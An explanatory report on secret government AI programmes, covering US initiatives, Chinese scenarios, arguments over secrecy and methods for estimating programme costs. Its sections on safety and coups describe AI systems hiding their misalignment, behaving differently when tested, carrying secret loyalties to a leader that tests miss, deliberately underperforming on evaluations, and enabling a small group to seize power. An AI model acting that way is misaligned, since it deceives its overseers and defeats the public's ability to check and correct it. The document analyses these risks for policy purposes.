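# Secret State AI Programmes: Risks, Disclosure Duties and International Verification

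## What a secret state AI programme would be, and what is publicly known

A secret state AI programme would be a project to build very capable artificial intelligence. A government would own, fund or direct the project, or supply its computing, and would hide something important about it from people entitled to know. The work could take place in a government laboratory or a company. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that any state runs a secret programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The public record includes an official American proposal for a national AGI effort, two US initiatives with confusing names, and a debate among analysts about what the Chinese government would do with an exceptionally strong model.

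### AGI, training and compute

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Experts disagree about the exact definition. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called AGI "not a super useful term", and researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that a hundred experts would probably give a hundred different definitions. The Federation of American Scientists quotes both in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). It also reports on a September 2025 meeting of about 80 specialists and officials, many of whom preferred to define AGI by particular abilities, such as automating much of AI research itself. A government official can truthfully deny running an AGI programme under one definition while running one under another, so questions about specific abilities are harder to evade.

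Developers train a model with a program that works through enormous amounts of text, images or practice tasks and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the results. Running the finished model uses the weights without changing them. Training a leading model takes months on many thousands of chips, whereas running it for a few hundred officials takes a small fraction of that hardware. The weights are a large file, so a government can obtain a very capable model without training one if a company gives it a copy.

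Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and analysts measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. To compare sites with different chips, they convert the chips to H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s draw roughly 130 to 150 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. If they ran for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their top speed, they would perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million operations, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

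### What a government can hide, and from whom

A state can hide an AI project's existence, its cost, the capability of its systems or their purpose, and it can hide one of these without hiding the others. US officials did not admit that the American military had weapons in orbit until September 2026, when the Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, revealed it, according to the trade publication Defense One. The Central Intelligence Agency's existence is public but its cost is secret; the US government publishes yearly totals for intelligence spending without giving the agency's share. The Soviet organisation Biopreparat hid its purpose by posing as a civilian maker of medicines while it developed biological weapons.

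AI capability is especially easy to keep secret, because nobody can tell what a model can do by looking at the building that houses it. The public has already lost one source of information in the United States, where a small Commerce Department unit that tests companies' new models for safety has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Congress began asking why in August. The unit tests other organisations' models on a budget of $10 million a year, so this is very different from a secret programme. But legislators have lost government findings they could have used to check what companies and officials told them.

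A state may hide a programme from the public, the legislature, allies or rivals, and foreign governments sometimes learn of it before the legislature does. American officials hid the wartime Manhattan Project from most of Congress while Soviet spies reported on it. In the 1970s British governments funded Chevaline, an upgrade to the Polaris nuclear missile, but ministers did not tell Parliament about the project and its cost of about £1 billion until 1980. The United States had known about it for years because Britain used American test sites.

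Chevaline was deliberately concealed from Parliament, which votes the money and had a right to know what it was buying. Ordinary classification works differently. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) explains that the commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000, receives secret briefings and puts some of what it learns into a classified annex. The annex's existence is public, and readers with clearance can open it. A project can also be under-budgeted without being secret. In July 2024 the Pentagon put the cost of Sentinel, its new land-based nuclear missile, at about $141 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate, and Congress had known of the missile throughout. So a gap between an AI project's stated budget and its real cost is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove deceit.

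### Degrees of state backing

State involvement in AI development can take several forms between a fully private company and a government laboratory, and each leaves different traces. The state can subsidise a company through grants, tax relief, cheap power or time on a public supercomputer, while the company decides what to build. Under a contract, the state buys something specific, and the purchase appears in procurement records unless officials classify them.

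Direction goes further, because officials decide what a private firm works on, who may use the result, or whose orders come first. In the United States, for example, a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, obliges suppliers to fill an order ahead of all those without one. Direction may cost the government almost nothing, so an auditor who looks only at budgets can miss it.

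Under ownership, the state runs the laboratory itself or holds shares in the company. Ownership can overlap with direction. For example, Chinese state bodies sometimes take a "golden share", a small stake with special rights, such as a board seat, that give them far more influence than their investment alone would.

### What the United States has proposed and announced

The best-known official call for a state AGI programme came on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made it the first of 32 recommendations. The commission wrote that Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It described AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that they would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a much higher bar. It specifically asked for broad authority for multiyear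 contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a DX rating for items that the AI industry needs. Under these measures, companies would build the systems, with the government backing them through contracts and direction.

All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They did not ask for secrecy in this recommendation, though a reader might infer it from the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Tong and Martina (2024) noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission offered no specific investment strategies. The Commission's advice does not bind Congress.

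A year later President Donald Trump made the same comparison about a different programme. His executive order of 24 November, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), is about AI for science and does not mention AGI. It makes the Department of Energy responsible for a platform that joins national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and the government's scientific data. Researchers are to use the platform to train models for particular sciences, and AI agents are to test hypotheses and run automated experiments. The Department of Energy (2025) said the goal was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

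Genesis is therefore an announced, state-run AI project with a stated purpose, but an overseer would still want to know more about it. The platform must support large-scale model training, and hardware that can train large chemistry models can also train general ones. Classification rules apply to parts of the work. Trump's order, published in the Federal Register, contains no budget figure and leaves funding to later appropriations. It set a target of demonstrating the platform on at least one scientific problem within 270 days, by 21 August 2026. The Energy Secretary must report on progress every year to the President, through the White House science adviser and budget office, but the order creates no duty to report to Congress or the public. None of this shows that anyone has misused Genesis or hidden any part of it.

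The Super Intelligence Force is a task force of officials, though its name suggests a secret AGI project. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Outlook India reported in *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. He announced the Force five days later, so its name refers to AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with senior figures from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

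The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends about 12 February 2027. The White House may extend the work or move it to an agency, according to *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* (Hindustan Times). The report to the President is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times).

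So far the Force has dealt with companies' conduct and has announced no plan to build a model. At its first meeting it agreed to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and hacks, and it did not discuss new laws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors of model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Force is separate from a Justice Department body with nearly the same name that coordinates law enforcement, described in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

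The Force's leadership makes it relevant to secrecy, because the head of the intelligence agencies is now in charge of much of the government's contact with the companies that build the strongest models. According to the Hindustan Times, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the arrangement lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

Many specialists doubt that a government could build AGI through a new Manhattan Project. At the 2025 meeting that the Federation of American Scientists organised, participants argued that the original project depended on secrecy, central control and the government's dominance of the field. In AI, private firms lead and research is largely open and international, so the participants thought a state-led effort infeasible and possibly counterproductive. Their argument is strong against a government that starts from nothing, but weaker against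 one that lets companies build AGI and then takes control of it, which is the possibility that analysts of China take most seriously.

### What analysts think China might do

The same participants judged, from public information, that AGI plays a smaller part in Chinese strategy than in Silicon Valley's. They saw Beijing as more interested in spreading AI across manufacturing, health care and other existing industries. They also stressed that outsiders can see little of Chinese decision-making.

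*China's Mythos Moment*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in July 2026, considers what Beijing would do once a Chinese laboratory matched Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose potential for cyberattacks had alarmed the White House. It describes three possible outcomes. The company might publish the model for anyone to download. Ministries and trusted firms might get it first, with a slow and limited release to everyone else. Or the security services might keep the full model inside the laboratory and government ministries, while the public received a deliberately weakened version. In this last case the company would still look like a normal AI business, but what its best model could do and how the state was using it would be secret.

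Three of the four contributors put the probability of this lockdown at 10%, 15% and 20%. The fourth, Irene Zhang, put it at 45% and thought it the most likely outcome. Those who doubted it argued that private laboratories had produced the good models without the state, and that President Xi Jinping had learned from an earlier crackdown on technology firms that the state is a poor substitute for them. One expected tighter regulation, golden shares and minority state investment instead of nationalisation. Another pointed to Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model that its developer had released openly, apparently without close official scrutiny.

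Zhang cited historical precedents for a secret Chinese programme. The Chinese state kept its nuclear weapons and satellite programme, "Two Bombs, One Satellite", highly classified in its early years. Under the "Third Front" policy, it built whole secret cities in the remote west to hide its defence industry from the United States and the Soviet Union. But Zhang thought a hidden AI laboratory would be hard to staff from scratch, because China has few star AI researchers, they know one another, and many have lived abroad. Zhang considered it more plausible that Beijing would absorb part of an existing company.

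These are four colleagues' guesses about an imaginary model, and the spread from 10% to 45% shows how little evidence they had. Reuters reported on 7 July, in an article ChinaTalk cites, that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits would be consistent with either a staged release or a lockdown.

The absence of a known case is only modestly reassuring. Some scientists on "Two Bombs, One Satellite" could not talk publicly about their work until decades later, so a long public silence does not rule out a large programme. Zhang thinks a frontier model is easier to hide than mines and factories. That is plausible for a finished model, which is a file that a ministry can run on modest hardware, but less plausible for the training run, which needs tens of thousands of chips and enough power to run them.

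## Judging whether secrecy adds to the danger

Hardly anyone in the debate about secret AGI wants to publish everything or hide everything. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues for telling the public what the newest systems can do, but would still keep the weights from terrorists. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also worked at OpenAI, argues in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) for guarding AI laboratories like weapons programmes, partly because a secure lead would leave time for safety work. A useful judgement about secrecy therefore has to specify what a project hides and from whom. Most of the arguments are based on reasoning about systems that did not yet exist, supported by a few historical cases and interviews.

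### Fewer people check whether the system is safe

In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that a new frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that delay, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and officials who might shut them down. Meanwhile, only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the latest systems could do. A few dozen people would have to work out whether those systems were aligned, meaning that they pursued the goals their makers intended. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

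Some misaligned systems would fail in ways that engineers could see and correct, but others would try to hide their faults. Kokotajlo expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few of these hidden faults. He thinks a single one could be catastrophic in a system more capable than people. He concludes that a secret project would most likely end with misaligned superhuman systems that its leaders believed were safe. He also puts rough odds on the different types of misalignment, but they add up to 95% and include types he never defines, so they do little to support his argument.

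The figure of three to nine months is an impression of ordinary commercial practice. A state that hid its systems' abilities would lengthen this existing gap. How much AI advances during the gap matters more than its length. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a few people could use AI to seize power, describes the same gap and adds that a few months could hide an enormous difference in ability once AI speeds up AI research.

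Openness would help only if outsiders could find faults that insiders miss and the people in charge acted on them. Outsiders probably could find more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that very different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, and that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. Many independent attempts at that problem are better than a few. Kokotajlo estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. It is less certain that leaders would listen. Kokotajlo admits that the same few people would still make the decisions, though they would hear from a wider range of critics.

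His own historical example can be used to argue either way about whether secrecy adds to the danger. A small group of Manhattan Project physicists, working in secret, worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued for a while and correctly concluded that it would not. But they had well-tested laws to calculate with, and nobody has equivalent laws that predict what goals a neural network will acquire in training, so a small group could more easily be wrong about an AI system without realising it.

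A government could reply that it can give outside experts security clearances and let them in. This might even improve on current practice, since *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) observes that private companies already develop AI with minimal oversight. Kokotajlo doubts that the White House would bring in many experts, because each one could leak information. He also expects the project's leaders to win over the President early, after which a whistleblower would look like a traitor. Because these objections are about incentives, a legislature could partly address them with a binding rule that requires a minimum number of independent cleared reviewers and protects the staff who speak to them.

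Kokotajlo goes further, proposing that companies publish their internal systems' test scores once the systems reach a set level, keep a public safety case up to date, and let employees criticise it without prior approval. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models that companies still use only internally. He accepts that hostile groups would learn some things sooner. A government could instead publish the scores and the safety case but refuse the wider access, which carries more risk of misuse.

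### A small group gains unmatched power

Forethought argues that nobody can seize a country alone. Soldiers, officials and workers have to cooperate, and their ability to refuse has always constrained rulers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coup attempts were rare in mature democracies because soldiers stayed loyal to democratic institutions. If AI systems could replace soldiers, officials and workers, whoever controlled the systems would no longer need their cooperation. Forethought concludes that a few people, or even one, could then take over an established democracy. This would require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report came out. Forethought describes three mechanisms for such a takeover, and secrecy matters more in some than in others.

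In the simplest case, the AI systems openly obey a leader. An army or ministry replaces staff with AI, often under pressure from a foreign rival or an emergency. The head of state, who may formally command the armed forces, insists that the systems follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the leader, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. When the leader later gives an illegal order, some of the systems carry it out. None of this requires secrecy. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces such a plan and goes ahead despite resignations and a press outcry. Still, if officials hid the rules on whom the systems obey, nobody could object before deployment.

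Secret loyalty is closer to espionage. In one scenario, a chief executive replaces most human engineers with AI that follows instructions, then orders the AI to build the next generation of models to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next. Eventually the company supplies the models to a government or an army, whose tests fail to detect the loyalty.

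This can work only if few humans remain in the development process and auditors have weaker tools or less access than the developer. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic, easy to discover and took a great deal of technical work to plant. The secret here is the system's purpose, which may be hidden even from the officials who own the project. Auditors would be more likely to uncover it if they could inspect the training data, code and logs, and if separate human teams controlled separate stages of development.

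Exclusive access to the strongest AI models can be dangerous even if the army and ministries don't use AI. Rising costs, faster AI research or a government-led merger of projects could leave only one or two in the lead. Their leaders could restrict the strongest models for security reasons while keeping access themselves, and AI could replace the researchers who used to need access. A handful of people would then have far better help than anyone else with weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy. They might use it to win elections and dismantle the checks on their power or, if the army has autonomous weapons, to hack them.

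They might also build their own weapons. Assembling a private army now takes many people and a long time, so others would notice, but Forethought thinks automated design and manufacture could make it fast and secret. This route is the most demanding because it needs factories and robots that work without people. Hidden capability is central to exclusive access, since legislators and courts cannot restrain an advantage they do not know about. A secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests to hide its owners' advantage.

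An obvious reply is that a dictatorship might develop the technology first. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would belong to Xi Jinping personally if China controlled it, and would be subject to no checks. Their report for Gladstone AI draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. But they share Forethought's worry about an American project. They expect a few people to end up in control of the technology, say security would require this group to stay small, and think existing checks and balances would fail. They still recommend funding that the project could carry over from year to year, while noting that Congress gives up some of its power over a budget when it allows this.

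Forethought concedes that merging AI projects could reduce racing, fund more safety work and protect weights better, but it would avoid a merger unless other risks made one necessary. Where publication would be dangerous, it accepts secrecy but wants several independent groups to have access: project staff, executive officials, legislators from every major party and expert auditors. Access would also depend on what the AI can do. Several government bodies would oversee military systems, people who secure critical computers would get hacking tools first, and most strategic advice would be widely available. The risk of a coup is therefore a strong argument against secrecy that leaves one chain of command in sole possession of the technology, but a much weaker one against secrecy that keeps several competing institutions informed.

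### Rivals assume the worst

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race. One is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The other is that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what is at stake. If both are true, a rival that discovers an American project must treat it as a threat to its own existence. The rival will steal the results and keep pace or, if it cannot, may attack the project before it succeeds. Either way, the project fails to make the United States safe.

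Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not try to stop the United States from building superintelligence. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. It might expect to win the race itself, but only if the race was so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Or the United States might keep its progress secret. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is unlikely, because a rival could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the activity of researchers.

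Partial secrecy may be worse than either full secrecy or full openness. A rival that can see the buildings but not the abilities or purpose of the systems inside has to guess, and a cautious government will guess high. This problem is worse with AI than with older weapons. Planes and missiles are easy to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out, whereas estimates of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each believe it would win a war.

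Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if its rival does, but prefers to race if its rival races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state believes with probability p that its rival is holding back, its expected score is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, for racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. In this example, a state can doubt its rival a lot and still do better by holding back, but the rival's secrecy could lower p below 1/9.

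The result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to racing alone. If that payoff rises to 9, a state should hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival is doing the same. At 10 or above, no amount of trust is enough to justify holding back. Katzke and Futerman think the payoff is small because a lone racer would still risk war, loss of control over its own system and the end of its democracy. Someone who thinks a lone racer could manage those risks would choose a much higher number, and much of the disagreement about racing is over how large this number should be.

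In another of their examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. They also see a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They therefore build it, but would hold back if inspections convinced them that the chance of China building it was only 5%. So if the Chinese government were doing very little but hid this, its secrecy could provoke a race that openness would have prevented.

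Real governments may not behave like this. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI, since its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over something apparently harmless. They do not rule it out, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also find that China is not obviously racing, at least in public, and that secrecy has not reached the level of the nuclear arms race. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. Secrecy can therefore add to the danger even if nobody is considering war, because it makes pessimistic guesses hard to disprove.

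### The case for secrecy: theft, sabotage and publicity

Aschenbrenner is mainly concerned with theft. A spy who copies a model's weights gets the result of enormous spending. A spy could also steal the technical methods for building the model, which he calls algorithmic secrets. He estimates that the American lead in these could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. If China stole either, it might rush to superintelligence without safety precautions, and the United States would have to rush too. American developers could spend an extra six months on alignment at the critical stage if they led by one or two years, but not if they led by one or two months. He concludes that the government must help to lock down the laboratories, with vetted staff, isolated data centres and strict limits on who knows what.

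The argument works only if the security holds, China cannot catch up by itself and American leaders use their lead to improve safety. All three conditions are doubtful. Harris and Harris, who favour very tight security, say that perfect security is impossible and call Chinese laboratories genuine contenders even without espionage. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned, and they question how the United States would turn a temporary lead into lasting safety. China would have to refrain from a preventive war, then either accept American terms or be defeated by force without unacceptable losses. Katzke and Futerman warn that extreme security could also deter the best researchers and concentrate the work in fewer places, which an enemy could attack more easily.

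Aschenbrenner's best historical evidence is a measurement of graphite that the physicist Enrico Fermi made in the autumn of 1940. Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in building a bomb, and his colleague Leo Szilard urged him not to publish. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong. With no American figure to check against, the Germans chose heavy water instead, a choice Aschenbrenner believes doomed their bomb.

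If he is right, the one result Fermi withheld mattered a great deal. But it was a technical detail, and physicists abroad already knew that fission research was under way. Aschenbrenner also thinks only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the key details of a given breakthrough. A government can closely guard weights and technical methods while publishing a project's existence, budget, abilities and purpose. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason for security but a weak one for concealing the programme itself.

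Harris and Harris also warn of sabotage. They visited a data centre with former special forces soldiers, one of whom described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could put a $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months. Simple, cheap additions to the building would block the lowest-cost versions of this attack. Harris and Harris also worry that local planning records and freedom-of-information requests could expose sensitive details. The public version of their report has long redactions and many anonymous sources, so readers cannot check much of the evidence. They told TIME (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*) that the full text had circulated inside the White House. Even if the findings are accurate, they justify hiding suppliers, layouts and defences, but not the project itself.

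Publicity might also speed up rivals, but this matters only if a rival has effort to spare and learns more from an announcement than from its spies. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China's leaders had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, which would be a reason not to alarm them. By April 2025 Harris and Harris thought China could hardly be pushing harder. They noted that it had announced 1 trillion yuan for AI infrastructure within days of the launch of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The timing might suggest that American publicity draws a response, although a plan that large presumably took more than a few days to prepare. Harris and Harris also expect China to know about an American superintelligence project from the start and to speed up its own work as a result, whether or not anyone announces the project.

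### Do rivals find out anyway?

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind, partly because he came to expect that rivals would race as hard as they could regardless and that the Chinese government would learn what was happening anyway. Secrecy would then mainly prevent the American public from knowing. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Chevaline was similar, except that the foreign government that knew about it was an ally.

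There is good evidence that the United States could not hide the existence of a large AI project. Harris and Harris report that everyone they spoke to, from intelligence officials to energy specialists, agreed that a superintelligence project's energy use would be impossible to conceal from adversaries. Spreading the computing across several US states would not help, because the links between sites would be too vulnerable. This evidence carries weight because it comes from people who want strict security. However, it applies to training on a huge scale, not to a ministry that only runs a finished model. It also concerns China's ability to detect an American project, and the United States may find it harder to detect a Chinese one.

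It is less certain that a rival would know how capable the systems are, because the rival would probably need a spy inside the laboratory to find out. Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and that it may sometimes know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does. They rely mostly on testimony from insiders and security professionals, along with some reported cases of hacking and theft. If the government tightened security as they recommend, Kokotajlo's claim would become less true, because a rival would learn more from a published test score.

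The historical record is also biased, because people mostly hear about the secrets that leaked. Fermi's graphite measurement stayed secret long enough to matter, and a delay of six months may be valuable when AI changes quickly. Besides China, an announcement also reaches competing American companies, smaller states and criminal groups, some of which could not have found out by spying.

Kokotajlo believes that rivals are already racing as hard as they can, which conflicts with what Rendall and colleagues see in China. If Rendall and colleagues are right, news of a sudden American advance could turn a moderate competitor into a determined one. But discovering a secret project could do the same, and the rival would have even less reason to believe the project was peaceful.

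Kokotajlo's reply therefore holds for a large project's existence and rough scale, but only partly for its capability. It does not cover the weights, which he would protect anyway. It is strongest for the safety case, because an account of how a developer tested for misalignment does little to speed up a rival and might help it avoid an accident that would harm everyone. Hiding that account also deprives the public of one of its few ways to judge the risk.

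### Applying the arguments to a particular project

Many classified programmes are hidden from the public but open to cleared legislators, auditors or inspectors. How much this access helps depends on what they can see. Overseers who receive only briefings know only what the project's leaders choose to tell them. Harris and Harris want overseers to talk to technical researchers directly and constantly, and write that some AI companies use their policy staff to filter what officials hear.

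Hiding a programme's cost is less directly dangerous than hiding its capability or purpose, but it denies the legislature the chance to refuse funding. According to Kokotajlo, the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding.

Readers can use the table by identifying which of the four things a project hides and finding the risks that follow. The last column shows what remains of each risk when capable overseers from more than one party and institution can question technical staff, bring in experts and stop the work. More of each risk remains when the overseers are weaker.

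| Risk | Hidden thing that drives it | What remains if the public is kept out but cleared overseers know |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people check the safety case | Capability | Some of it. Cleared experts can find faults, but thousands of outside researchers still cannot help. |
| AI staff obey one leader | Purpose, especially the rules on whom the systems obey | Less, if overseers can block deployment. A popular leader could still do this openly. |
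| Systems are secretly loyal to someone | Purpose, possibly hidden from the project's own officials | Much of it, unless auditors can examine training data, code and logs. |
| A few people have exclusive access to the strongest systems | Capability, and existence if nobody outside knows of the project | Much less, if overseers can use the systems themselves. Most of it, if they only receive reports. |
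| The legislature cannot refuse or stop the project | Existence and cost | Little, if the members who decide on the money see the true figures. |
| Rivals assume the worst and race or attack | Capability and purpose, and existence if they discover a project that a state has denied | Nearly all of it. A foreign government has little reason to trust another state's overseers. |
| Spies steal weights or technical methods | None of the four. Weak security is the cause. | All of it, plus a small added risk of leaks from each person with access. |
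| Saboteurs damage the data centre | None of the four. Exposed sites and suppliers are the cause. | All of it, although overseers can insist on better defences. |
| Publicity speeds up rivals | None. Disclosure of capability is the cause. | Little, unless overseers leak. Rivals may still react to construction they can see. |

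## Working out what a programme really costs

Legislators and auditors who doubt a project's stated budget can estimate the cost themselves. They list everything the project has to buy, price each item, compare the total with the budget and ask officials to explain the difference. Many prices are uncertain, so the estimate is a range, and a stated budget within it is no cause for suspicion.

### Listing and pricing the inputs

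An auditor starts with the chips because they usually cost the most, and multiplies the number of H100-equivalents by a price per chip that includes servers and networking. Builders price data centres by the megawatt, so the cost of the building, cooling and electrical equipment depends on how much power the chips need. The yearly electricity bill is that power multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year and by the local electricity price.

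Staff costs are harder to estimate because leading companies pay some AI researchers millions of dollars a year, while a government may pay its scientists much less or borrow them from other agencies. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models, and energy only 2% to 6%. An estimate that covers only hardware and power can therefore be far too low.

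Auditors can easily miss failed experiments or count them twice. Developers test many designs and abandon most of them before the final training run. If a project owns its chips, the purchase price covers these experiments, because they use the same hardware. If it rents computing by the hour, every experiment adds to the bill. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that less than half of that went to final training runs for the models it released.

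Running costs include repairs, guards, data, software and the computing needed to answer users' requests once the model is finished. If a whole government uses the model, that computing can cost more than training.

The estimate and the budget must also cover the same things over the same period. A state that buys a cluster of chips pays most of the cost in the first year, but an accountant may spread that cost over the years the chips stay useful. A state that rents chips pays for them as it uses them. If the project uses an army building, soldiers as guards or cheap electricity from a state-owned company, part of the cost falls on another organisation's budget. An auditor should record what the programme pays and what the state as a whole gives up.

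### A worked example with 100,000 H100-equivalents

Suppose a state builds a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents that draws 150 megawatts, and runs it at full capacity for a year. The table gives low and high estimates of the cost. The unit prices are round planning assumptions. An auditor should replace them with current quotes, because shortages can change chip prices quickly.

| Input | Assumption | Low | High |
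|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $25,000 to $40,000 per H100-equivalent | $2.5 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $10 million to $15 million per megawatt | $1.5 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Electricity for a year | 1.3 terawatt-hours at $60 to $100 per megawatt-hour | $0.08 billion | $0.13 billion |
| Repairs and spare parts for a year | 5% of the hardware price | $0.13 billion | $0.2 billion |
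| Staff for a year | 500 people at $500,000 to 1,000 people at $1 million | $0.25 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Data, software and security for a year | Allowance | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Failed experiments | They use the chips already counted | $0 | $0 |
| **Total for the first year** | | **$4.6 billion** | **$7.9 billion** |

The lower chip price suits newer hardware. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips costs roughly $3 million to $4 million and does the work of about 180 H100s, which comes to $17,000 to $22,000 per H100-equivalent, excluding the wider network and storage. Newer chips also need less power for the same work, so 150 megawatts would be a high estimate for them. A state that has to buy smuggled chips or use less efficient domestic ones could pay more than the amounts in the table.

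Chips and buildings make up about 80% to 90% of the first-year cost, and electricity less than 2%. Getting the electricity price wrong by half will therefore barely change an auditor's estimate, but miscounting the chips will change it a great deal.

Accountants could honestly report very different costs for the same site. If they spread the hardware over four years and the building over fifteen, the yearly cost falls to between $1.3 billion and $2.8 billion, before interest. Rental prices provide a check. The site supplies 876 million chip-hours a year, which would cost $1.8 billion to $2.6 billion to rent at $2 to $3 an hour, before staff costs. That is more than the yearly cost of owning and running the hardware, as one would expect, because the landlord wants a profit and has to cover idle time.

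Counting only the final training run gives the smallest figure. If the site spent 90 days on that run, it would use 216 million chip-hours, which would cost $432 million at $2 per chip-hour. This is between 5% and 10% of what the state would spend in the first year.

### DeepSeek and the cost of one training run

The best-known dispute over the cost of an AI model began with a technical report on DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024 by DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer. According to the report, training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and calculated a cost of $5.576 million. A month later, many commentators treated this figure as the price of catching up with American laboratories. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market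 value as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips.

Outsiders can check whether the number of chip-hours is plausible. Training takes about six operations (FLOP) for each weight in use and each token, which is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The main phase of training used 2.664 million chip-hours. If each chip performed 10^15 FLOP a second at full speed, the chips could perform 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. They therefore needed to average only about 34% of full speed, which is ordinary for a large training run.

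The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. It believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. This outside estimate could be well off, but even if exactly right, it is consistent with the $5.6 million figure for the DeepSeek-V3 run. A fleet of that size supplies 438 million chip-hours a year, of which the run used about 0.6%. The company also needed chips for experiments, other models and its users. DeepSeek-V3 alone therefore cost much less than $1.6 billion, but a newcomer would have to spend much more than $5.6 million to produce it.

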